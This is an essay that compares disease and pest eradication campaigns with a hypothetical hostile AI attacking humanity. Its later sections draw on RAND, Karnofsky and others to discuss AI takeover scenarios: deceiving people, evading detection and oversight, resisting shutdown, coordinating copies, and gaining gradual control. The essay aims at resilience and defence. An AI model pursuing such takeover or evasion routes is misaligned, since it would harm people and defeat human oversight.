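The last strain of rinderpest, in and around Somalia, often made cattle only mildly ill, so herders and vets could easily miss it. Wild buffalo became much sicker, so in this case the wild hosts helped the campaign by revealing where the virus was present. The last known outbreak was among buffalo in Kenya in 2001, and international agencies declared rinderpest eradicated in 2011.

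### Malaria

WHO's global malaria program, launched in 1955, depended on finishing its spraying before mosquitoes resistant to the insecticide DDT became common. Teams would spray DDT on the inside walls of houses for several years, leaving too few mosquitoes to pass the parasite on. The infections already in people would then die out, and spraying could stop.

WHO's plan to eradicate malaria worked in much of Europe and several countries elsewhere, and it nearly worked in Sri Lanka, which had fewer than 20 cases in 1963. Sri Lanka then stopped spraying, and by 1969 it had more than half a million cases a year. That year WHO gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in the near term. Malaria killed about 600,000 people in 2024.

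The program did not meet several of the conditions. People who have had malaria repeatedly can carry the parasite without feeling ill, and one species of the parasite can lie dormant in the liver for months or years. In the worst-affected parts of Africa, one infection could lead to more than a hundred others, so a campaign would have had to prevent over 99 percent of transmission. The program largely left out tropical Africa, so it was never really global. Mosquitoes also became resistant to DDT, parasites became resistant to the main drug, and donors lost interest.

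Sri Lanka eventually eliminated malaria, and WHO certified the country malaria-free in 2016. It still has mosquitoes that can carry the parasite, so it has to find and treat infected travelers quickly.

### Polio and Guinea worm

When governments committed in 1988 to eradicating polio, the disease was paralyzing an estimated 350,000 people a year. A decade later, Salisbury's *Report of the Workgroup on Disease Elimination/Eradication and Sustainable Health Development* already listed polio beside smallpox among the successes of eradication campaigns. Two of the three types of wild poliovirus have since disappeared.

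The third still circulates in Pakistan and Afghanistan. It paralyzed 52 people in 2025, 31 in Pakistan and 21 in Afghanistan (Herriman, *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan*, 2026). In 2026, Afghanistan had registered 42 cases by October 23 (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026), and Pakistan reached 12 on December 4 (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026*, 2026). Together, the two countries had already passed their 2025 total.

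Polio is much harder to find than smallpox, because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. Fifty-two cases of paralysis imply roughly 10,000 infections. A chain of 200 infections has a 37 percent chance of paralyzing nobody (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so the virus can pass through a city for months before a doctor sees a paralyzed patient. Health workers test sewage to find it sooner.

The polio vaccine works, but it does not reach every child. Herriman (2026), in *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026*, gives an estimate of 20,000 cases a year in Pakistan in the early 1990s, so the country has prevented more than 99 percent of its cases. Nine of its first 11 cases in 2026 were in the northwestern province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, where officials say insecurity has kept vaccinators from some children. Attackers in Pakistan have killed more than 200 polio workers and police guards. Distrust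 grew after the CIA used a sham vaccination drive in its search for Osama bin Laden.

Afghan officials blame their country's rise in polio cases on the return of refugees from Pakistan. Returning families could well have brought the virus, but Afghanistan has had far more cases than Pakistan in 2026, so its own poor vaccination coverage is probably also to blame. The Taliban have restricted house-to-house vaccination. Because so many people cross the border, the two countries planned to vaccinate at the same time in December, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026). Pakistan alone aimed to reach more than 45 million children in a week.

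In poorly vaccinated areas, the weakened live virus in the oral polio vaccine can also start outbreaks, and in recent years these outbreaks have paralyzed more people than wild polio has. The campaign will therefore eventually have to stop using the oral vaccine, even though it is the most convenient tool available.

Guinea worm disease has no vaccine and no cure. People catch it by drinking unfiltered pond water, and about a year later a worm up to a meter long emerges painfully through the skin. Health workers hand out filters, treat ponds and keep patients out of drinking water sources. There were about 3.5 million cases a year in the mid-1980s. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) reports ten cases in 2025, the lowest annual total ever.

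The ten human cases understate how much Guinea worm remains, because the worm also infects dogs. Researchers believed it needed human hosts until 2012, when they found many infected dogs in Chad. By 2024 countries were reporting more than 600 infected animals a year, mostly dogs. The campaign had almost eliminated the worm in people when it discovered another part of the population that its measures had not reached. Dowdle allows that eradication remains possible if campaigners can also treat the animal hosts. In Chad, they pay people to report infected dogs and ask owners to tie the dogs up.

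| | Smallpox | Rinderpest | Malaria | Polio | Guinea worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are infections easy to see? | Yes | Mostly | Often not | Rarely | Yes, after a year |
| Can other animals sustain it? | No | Not for long without cattle | Mostly no, but mosquitoes spread it | No | Yes, dogs |
| Vaccine during the campaign? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Last natural case in 1977 | Last outbreak in 2001 | Global goal dropped in 1969 | 52 wild cases in 2025, at least 54 in 2026 | 10 human cases in 2025 |

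Campaigns can nearly eradicate a disease without a vaccine, and having a good vaccine does not guarantee eradication. Guinea worm cases fell by more than 99.99 percent without a vaccine, while polio persists despite a good one. The campaigns that eradicated smallpox and rinderpest had good vaccines, and they could also find infections and reach the hosts they needed to vaccinate.

Access depends on politics as much as on roads. Dowdle warned that war and civil disturbance can easily interrupt eradication programs, though he also thought they could get enemies talking. In 1995 former U.S. president Jimmy Carter negotiated a ceasefire of nearly six months in Sudan's civil war so that health workers could fight Guinea worm and other diseases.

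### Rats, mice and islands

Most successful animal eradications have taken place on islands, because the sea keeps new animals from arriving. In 2022 the ecologist Dena Spatz and her colleagues published a review of a century of attempts to remove introduced vertebrates. They counted 1,550 attempts on 998 islands, and 88 percent succeeded.

That high rate isn't the chance of clearing a population picked at random, because planners usually choose islands that seem to meet the conditions. The review probably also missed some early failures that nobody wrote up. Most of the islands were small, and few had large human populations.

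South Georgia, a British territory in the South Atlantic, is among the largest islands cleared of rats. The rats arrived on sealing and whaling ships and ate the eggs and chicks of seabirds and of a songbird found nowhere else. Between 2011 and 2015 a charity, the South Georgia Heritage Trust, spread poisoned bait by helicopter over more than 1,000 square kilometers. Glaciers divided the rats into separate populations, so the team could clear one section at a time without rats returning from the next. The glaciers were retreating, which would eventually have let rats cross between sections. In 2018, after searching with dogs and hundreds of detection devices, the team declared the island free of rats.

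Three years later, in the winter of 2021, conservationists baited all of Gough Island, another British territory in the South Atlantic, to eradicate the house mice that eat albatross chicks alive there. Gough is only about 65 square kilometers, but a camera recorded a mouse that December, and mice were soon widespread again. The island is so remote that they were almost certainly survivors. Some may have had too little bait within reach or preferred other food, but nobody has established which.

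A campaign against a large population can fail even if each animal has only a small chance of surviving. If a million mice each have one chance in 100,000 of surviving, about ten will survive on average, and the chance of killing them all is about 0.005 percent. For a 90 percent chance of killing them all, the team must cut each mouse's chance of survival to about one in ten million. Mice also live in smaller territories than rats, so a small gap in the bait can leave a whole family alive.

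Speed matters too. Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, notes that teams can remove some species, such as rodents, by applying one method once, while others require a series of operations and often a change of method to get the last animal. A single thorough operation gives the animals no time to breed or learn, just as Warden hoped simultaneous strikes would give an enemy no time to respond. But if a few animals survive, as on Gough, they breed and the team has to start again with a full population.

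### The cost of the last goats

Introduced goats had stripped the vegetation from much of Santiago, an island of 585 square kilometers in the Galápagos. In the early 2000s, hunters with dogs, helicopters and rifles killed more than 79,000 goats in under four and a half years. Felipe Cruz and his colleagues, who worked on the campaign, put the total cost at about $6.1 million.

The team spent $2 million on the last 1,000 goats. That was $2,000 per goat, about 40 times the cost of the first 78,000, which was around $50 each. After the last kill, the team spent nearly half a million dollars more to confirm that no goats were left.

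The pattern was similar on Raoul Island in New Zealand, which is a twentieth the size of Santiago. According to Bomford and O'Brien, the last five goats cost $10,000 each to remove, and hunters needed 1,000 days of work to find the final one. The campaign took 12 years. The goats that survived each annual cull had learned to avoid people and dogs, and the recovering vegetation gave them more cover and food. Their birth rate doubled, so hunters had to kill twice as large a share each year to keep the population falling.

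Campaigners have reduced these costs by using the animals' behavior. Hunters on Santiago fitted goats with radio collars and released them. Goats look for other goats, so these "Judas goats" led the hunters to groups they would otherwise have missed. The method suits only sociable species. Bomford and O'Brien report that it does not work with wild pigs, which are less inclined to join others.

### The screwworm's return

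The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living cattle and other warm-blooded animals. American scientists found a way to fight it by breeding male flies, sterilizing them and releasing them in huge numbers. This method becomes more effective as wild flies become scarce. The Gilmer Mirror's *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states* (2026) explains that a female mates only once, so one that mates with a sterile male will never have offspring.

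Suppose a fly population has a million wild males and would grow fivefold in each generation if left alone. If scientists release nine million sterile males in each generation, only a tenth of the first matings are fertile, and the population halves. The next release outnumbers the wild males 18 to one. The number of wild males then falls from 500,000 to about 132,000, 9,500, 50 and zero in successive generations. Nobody has to search for the last flies, because the sterile males find the remaining females.

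The same releases would fail if there were more than 2.25 million wild males at the start, because more than a fifth of matings would be fertile and the population would grow. The calculation also assumes that sterile and wild males mix evenly and that no flies arrive from elsewhere. A female that has already mated can enter the area and lay fertile eggs, however many sterile males are there.

The United States considered the screwworm fly eradicated in 1966, according to *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026). But flies kept crossing from Mexico, and the country had 95,000 cases in 1972. The United States and its neighbors then drove the fly south through Mexico and Central America, reaching Panama in the early 2000s. They kept it from returning by releasing sterile flies along the narrow border between Panama and Colombia.

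This elimination needed a permanent barrier, since the fly remained in South America and on some Caribbean islands. Bomford and O'Brien warned that such barriers are expensive and always at risk of failing. In 2023 Panama and Costa Rica found a new outbreak. It spread through every country in Central America and into Mexico, probably helped by people moving infested cattle illegally. Gibbs reports more than 209,400 animal cases and 2,850 human cases there by October 2026.

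The American animal health agency, APHIS, announced the first case of New World screwworm in the current American outbreak on June 3, 2026, in a three-week-old calf in Texas (*USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States*). By mid-November the fly was also in New Mexico and Arizona. *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge* (Charles, 2026) reports more than 100 American cases in November, over half of the total since June, and more than 1,500 active cases in Mexico. The fly's range now runs from South America to the southwestern United States.

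The campaign's success had also reduced its capacity to produce sterile flies. A plant in southern Mexico that once produced around 500 million a week closed in the early 2010s, when the front line was far to the south in Panama. A new plant in Texas, due to open in April 2027, will be able to supply 300 million a week.

Support for strict measures is also uneven. APHIS's *Current Status* describes a phased reopening of the border to Mexican cattle that began in August 2026. Charles reports that some American ranchers want to stop these imports again, but the government has refused. Cattle buyers want trade to resume, while ranchers near the outbreak bear more of the risk.

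### What the targets could not do

Whether the attacker can isolate a population matters more than how fast it breeds. Britain eradicated muskrats and coypus, two large rodents that multiply quickly but spread slowly. It failed to eradicate mink, which multiply more slowly but travel farther. A campaign in Scotland removed an isolated population of fewer than 5,000 muskrats, but muskrats survived in continental Europe, where the population was large and connected. Bomford and O'Brien cite both comparisons. These are only a few cases, but the screwworm and South Georgia's glaciers support the same conclusion. For a target with no center, links to other populations can be the best protection against a total attacker.

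Smallpox is a partial exception because it was present on several continents when the campaign began. Health workers could still isolate it one patient and one village at a time, but only because they could see the infections and most villagers wanted to help.

Pathogens and pests do adapt. Malaria parasites became resistant to drugs, and goats learned to fear hunters. If some rats inherit a tendency to avoid traps, trapping will leave those rats to breed. But this adaptation comes from selection or individual experience, and it requires some of the population to survive the attack. Rats can't work out where bait will fall next and warn the rats there, and flies can't sabotage the facility that breeds the sterile males released against them. The hunters on Santiago could use Judas goats repeatedly because the surviving goats had no way to discover the trick and tell one another. Dark-web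 dealers, by contrast, learned within hours what police had done at Hansa, because the police announced it.

When eradication campaigns have faced opponents who can plan, those opponents have been people. Armed groups have kept polio vaccinators out of whole districts. Recreational hunters in Australia are believed to have released goats so they could hunt them. When the U.S. Navy tried to shoot the goats on San Clemente Island in California, a group called Give Our Animals Time sued, which protected the goats better than their own caution had. The Navy had to switch for a while to nonlethal methods, which did not work.

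On the other hand, the attackers held back because they wanted to save the people and cattle that carried the disease, and conservationists try to limit harm to other wildlife. Britain's muskrat campaign killed seven other animals for every muskrat, including otters and thousands of water voles, and later ecologists thought such losses would no longer be acceptable. An attacker who didn't care about side effects would have had more ways to reach the last survivors. Campaigns against animals and microbes therefore probably understate both how well a target that can plan might defend itself and how much an unrestrained attacker might do.

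## Humanity as a target with many centers

A hostile AI that attacked humanity might show less restraint than an eradication campaign, but it would face a target that can plan.

Such an attack would probably fail. About eight billion people live under nearly 200 governments, none of which commands the rest. The most populous country has less than a fifth of the world's people, so disabling any one government would leave more than four fifths of humanity with their own leaders in place. People would also be very hard to eradicate because they live in deserts, on remote islands and in the Arctic, and they can warn one another of a threat, hide from it and invent substitutes for what they have lost.

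Societies have also kept functioning through enormous losses. Plague killed at least a third of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, yet the kingdoms endured, and England and France were at war again by 1355. However, most Europeans then lived on food from nearby fields, unlike most people today.

### Extinction, collapse and control

Most of these strengths protect humanity against extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from two other permanent disasters. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but can never restore a viable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, people lose any meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it, though they may stay healthy and even prosperous.

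Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each outcome needs its own evidence, so proof that AI could cause severe disruption would not prove that it could cause extinction. Likewise, ruling out extinction would not rule out lasting control. An attacker could gain lasting control without reaching the last survivors, as long as nobody could organize effective opposition, and billions of people could still be alive. Paralysis is closer to control than to extinction. Every government might still exist, but none could carry out its decisions or work with the others.

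### RAND's three scenarios

In May 2025, Vermeer's team at RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which tests the team's hypothesis that AI could not wipe out humanity. The report considers whether nuclear war, engineered pandemics or deliberate heating of the planet could kill everyone.

Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. Vermeer's team could not rule out extinction by pandemic, but it expected some communities to isolate themselves, which would make them hard to reach.

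The scenario that most challenged the hypothesis involved greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling it "a true extinction threat" that could falsify the hypothesis, though RAND found it unclear how AI would help cause it. Dispersal would not protect people from these gases because everyone shares one atmosphere.

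RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the goal of causing it
- control of key physical systems
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- a way to keep running without human maintainers

An AI that lacked even one of these would fail. RAND thought none of the three scenarios could plausibly cause extinction unless somebody intended it.

The findings are more reliable for the three threats than for AI in general, because RAND could not examine methods nobody has thought of. RAND also acknowledges that an attacker might combine several methods, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

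### How many survivors would be enough

Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher funded by the Forethought Foundation, asked whether the survivors of a collapse would die out within about a generation. She considered three cases:

- Half of humanity dies, but infrastructure and climate are unharmed. Rodriguez doubts that civilization would collapse everywhere and considers extinction exceedingly unlikely.
- Ninety percent die, with severe damage to infrastructure and climate. She considers extinction very unlikely.
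- All but 800,000 people die, with similar damage. She considers extinction fairly unlikely.

Her reasons are mostly practical. Between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, and many of them already know how to live without modern supply systems. Others could live on leftover food and fuel for a year to a decade while they learned.

Learning might be harder than that suggests. Rodriguez discusses the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 men died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills of the local Inuit. But she argues that future survivors would have manuals, tools and experienced farmers to learn from.

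She estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls below a threshold somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. This is compatible with Vermeer's lower figure of a few thousand, because a population that could recover may still be more likely to die out.

Humanity's survival depends heavily on whether groups of survivors face separate dangers. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about one in 3,000. If the same people live in 80 groups of 100,000, with the same risk per group, the chance rises to 45 percent. Rodriguez doubts that such large groups would face such a high risk, and she notes that linked fates would make extinction more likely than these calculations suggest.

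If an attacker kept hunting survivors, their chances would no longer be independent. Rodriguez considers catastrophes that strike once and end, and she sets aside both a second catastrophe and centuries of stagnation. She also spent only five to ten hours on whether people could live without systems that supply food, water and power, and one or two hours on conflict among survivors. She calls the work a first step, and it is better evidence about recovery from a disaster than about survival under a continuing attack.

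### Control with most people alive

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to RAND from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, objects that those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. The Netherlands surrendered to Germany in May 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the country's nine million inhabitants. An AI that gained control in this way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any pace.

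The percentage oversimplifies the Dutch example. Five days of fighting had also killed more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers, and General Henri Winkelman had the authority to surrender for nearly all the forces in the country, which nobody could do for humanity.

But an attacker might not need one. If each of 195 governments had an independent 5 percent chance of refusing to give in, about ten would hold out on average. Those ten could prevent lasting control only if they were strong enough to threaten it, whereas a single hidden community can defeat an attempt at extinction just by surviving. The governments that gave in might also be useful to the attacker. Most Dutch civil servants stayed in their jobs under the occupation, and Venezuela's ministries kept working for Maduro's successor.

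In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs could defeat humanity even if none was more intelligent than a person. By "defeat" he meant kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He imagined the first AI that can do any job a person can do remotely from a computer. Training it would take far more computing power than running it, so its owner could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. That would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to pay for more.

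Karnofsky deliberately assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and would cooperate to do so. The second assumption matters most for a target with many centers. Ownership by rival companies and governments would not protect people if all the AIs worked together, but otherwise some AIs could help people resist the others. Millions of copies may also have trouble coordinating, as the Quebec cells did, though copies of one system might agree more easily than people do.

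The AIs would also start out as a fairly centralized target. Karnofsky concedes that people who discovered the danger early could shut down the few areas that held most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need human allies, or enough secrecy to build up resources that people could not switch off. He thinks a large population of AIs would probably manage this, but that is his judgment and does not follow from the size of the population.

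Current AI systems are probably far from able to cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that existing systems could not do this. They would first have to improve greatly at long-term planning, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Companies have released stronger models since the report came out early in the year, and Axios also notes recent cases of AI agents acting on their own in harmful ways.

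Control could also pass to AI without an attack. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people and institutions handing over increasingly important decisions until they cannot realistically take them back. Delegation does not have to end this way, because people may keep the right to overrule a system and the means to replace it. But a gradual loss of control would bypass many of humanity's defenses. There would be no attack to prompt people to rebuild, and each step might look like a sensible way to save money.

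### Food after a global loss of infrastructure

Hungry people have little time to organize, so food affects the risks of collapse and control as well as extinction. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimated what harvests would be if a worldwide loss of electricity stopped the production of fertilizer, pesticides and fuel. They fitted a statistical model to existing yields of wheat, rice, corn and soybeans, which supply 57 percent of the calories people eat, then reduced or removed the industrial inputs in the model.

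In the first year, farmers could use remaining stocks, and yield losses ranged from 15 percent for soybeans to 37 percent for wheat. Once the stocks were gone, losses ranged from 35 percent for rice to 48 percent for wheat and corn. The most industrialized farming regions lost the most, up to 75 percent in parts of central Europe. Africa lost less, an average of about 26 percent over the two stages, because many of its farmers use few industrial inputs.

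Moersdorf and colleagues think the real losses would probably be larger. Their model leaves out seed shortages and farmers' inexperience with draft animals, and it assumes that some transport still works and that farmers can get hand tools. But much of the world's corn and soybean crop now feeds animals, and people could eat it instead. The model also implausibly predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10 percent without pesticides, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

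Trade would spread the shortages. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) applied these yield losses to a model of trade between countries. In the model, most countries lost between 25 and 50 percent of their imports of the main crops. In a separate scenario, where smoke from a nuclear war blocked sunlight, most countries lost at least half of these imports.

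These results are probably optimistic too, because each country in the model cuts its exports only in proportion to its harvest. Suppose a country grows 100 tons of wheat, eats 70 and exports 30. If its harvest falls to 60, the model has it export 18 and keep 42. A real government would probably keep all 60, and importers would get nothing.

Whether people can improvise depends on how much organization survives. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers food made by microbes that feed on natural gas. Feeding one person this way would take about 6 percent of current US electricity generation per person. A working country could probably spare that much power, but small groups of survivors would struggle to build or maintain the equipment.

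### Five properties of humanity

The four properties that the argument about paralysis merges, together with exposure to common causes, give a mixed picture.

| Property | What protects humanity | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Nearly 200 governments, with no common command | Five countries grow most of the main staple crops, and many states share software and suppliers |
| Replaceability | Deputies and successors for most official posts | Scarce specialists and custom-made equipment |
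| Regenerative capacity | New officials within days or weeks | Large equipment takes months or years, and population takes generations |
| Strategic capacity | Individual states can plan, negotiate and learn | No institution can commit them all, and agreement is slow |
| Exposure to common causes | Separate power grids, varied climates and different ways of farming | One atmosphere, pandemics, shared software and global trade |

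Political concentration is low, which supports step 5 of the argument. But this helps mostly against an attacker who wants to kill everyone or force a single surrender, and it does not make shared supplies any less concentrated.

### The speeds of recovery

Countries can replace officials within days or weeks, as Venezuela and Iran did in 2026, but equipment takes much longer. Moersdorf and colleagues put the production time for a large transformer at 12 to 24 months, even with the factories working. Training an experienced surgeon or power engineer can take ten years or more.

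Population recovers most slowly. At its fastest, in the 1960s, it grew by little more than 2 percent a year, and it now grows by less than 1 percent. At 2 percent, humanity would need 35 years to recover from losing half its people, 116 years from losing 90 percent, and about 465 years to grow from 800,000 back to eight billion. Growth in the 1960s also relied on vaccines, antibiotics and modern farming, which survivors might not have. Small communities with plenty of land have sometimes grown faster, but even at their rates, births could offset almost none of the losses from an attack that lasted a year or two.

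These speeds matter most when something that recovers quickly depends on something that recovers slowly. A country can appoint a new energy minister in a day, but the minister cannot restore power without transformers. Moersdorf and colleagues report that the world's food reserves typically last four to seven months. If a global failure destroyed many transformers at once, those reserves would run out long before most replacements arrived, and people would depend on reduced harvests.

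### Shared systems and a divided world

The world has nearly 200 governments, but the societies they govern depend on some of the same systems. Electricity comes from many separate grids, so a fault like the one that blacked out Spain and Portugal would not spread around the world. But software faults can easily cross borders. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals in many countries.

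CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than two hours, and most organizations recovered within days, though staff had to repair many machines by hand. The failure showed how far one mistake can spread, but it was a mild test of recovery because it affected fewer than 1 percent of Windows computers, the power stayed on, and CrowdStrike wanted to fix the problem.

Humanity's ability to learn is also less of an advantage if the attacker can learn too. Unlike a virus, an AI could study a failed attempt and immediately share what it learned with its copies. People could also use AI to study attacks, if they could trust it. Each visible attempt would give defenders information, so a capable attacker would have reason to make few of them. Nobody knows which side would learn faster, and past conflicts are a poor guide because both sides were human.

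An attacker might also set states against one another, as Cortés did in Mexico. RAND's *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025) considers a version of this danger and argues that AI is unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to contain crises and nuclear deterrence discourages aggression.

That is somewhat reassuring about war, but an attacker seeking control would need only enough mistrust to keep governments from cooperating. Food shortages could create this mistrust without an attacker. Moersdorf and colleagues warn that one country's food export ban can lead others to impose their own, causing hunger even where enough food exists.

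Division also has benefits, because rival states have reasons to keep their own weapons, satellites and software, so a single flaw is less likely to disable them all. Closer cooperation would improve humanity's strategic capacity, but if it led every government to rely on the same systems, it would also increase the danger that one failure would affect all of them. Governments can avoid some of this trade-off by agreeing on what to do in a crisis while keeping their equipment separate.

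### Would an AI still need people?

AI depends on people to run power stations, repair data centers and make chips. RAND argued that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI needs would almost certainly shut down. An AI that killed these workers before robots could replace them would therefore destroy itself.

An attacker's need for human workers would be a strong argument against early extinction but a weak one against control, since the attacker would have a reason to keep them alive and obedient. Refusing to cooperate could give workers power over the attacker, but only if enough of them refused together. A few hundred engineers who walked out might be easy to replace with others who needed the pay. The protection will also weaken as robots take over more physical work, though nobody knows when they will be able to maintain an entire industrial economy.

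### Strengthening recovery

The most useful preparations would shorten the slowest repairs or help people survive until they are finished. Countries could stock spare transformers and agree on standard designs, so that one spare would fit many sites. Moersdorf and colleagues recommend protecting grids, developing foods that need little industry, setting up backup communications, and agreeing in advance how to handle export bans. They cite Argentina's existing plan to feed its people during a nuclear winter. They also want farms to depend less on industrial inputs, but warn that organic farming may need more land and that larger food reserves could raise prices for people who already struggle to eat.

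*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), a model of civilizations that collapse and recover, gives some support for using resources more slowly. In all seven of its collapse-prone futures, a civilization's rate of resource depletion is one of the two inputs that most affect its resilience. No one can check such a model against a real global collapse, so it is a much weaker guide than the experience of repairing grids.

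Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching for pandemics, all of which would help whether or not AI was involved. He also supports AI safety research but opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits. RAND's study is a weak basis for opposing a halt, because it considered only extinction and so cannot show that the benefits outweigh the risks of collapse or loss of control.

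In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy as countries build AI agents into complex economic and technical systems. For a country worried about control, that would mean keeping staff who can run essential services without AI and who practice doing so. It would also mean deciding in advance who may switch a system off and keeping an alternative ready, since a legal right to overrule a system is of little use if nobody can do its work.

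A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) objects that resilience efforts are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. That is true, and food stocks would not help much against an AI that already controlled their distribution. But some of these preparations make prevention easier. A government that would cause a blackout by shutting down a suspicious AI has a strong reason to wait. With engineers who can run the grid by hand, it could act on the first day.
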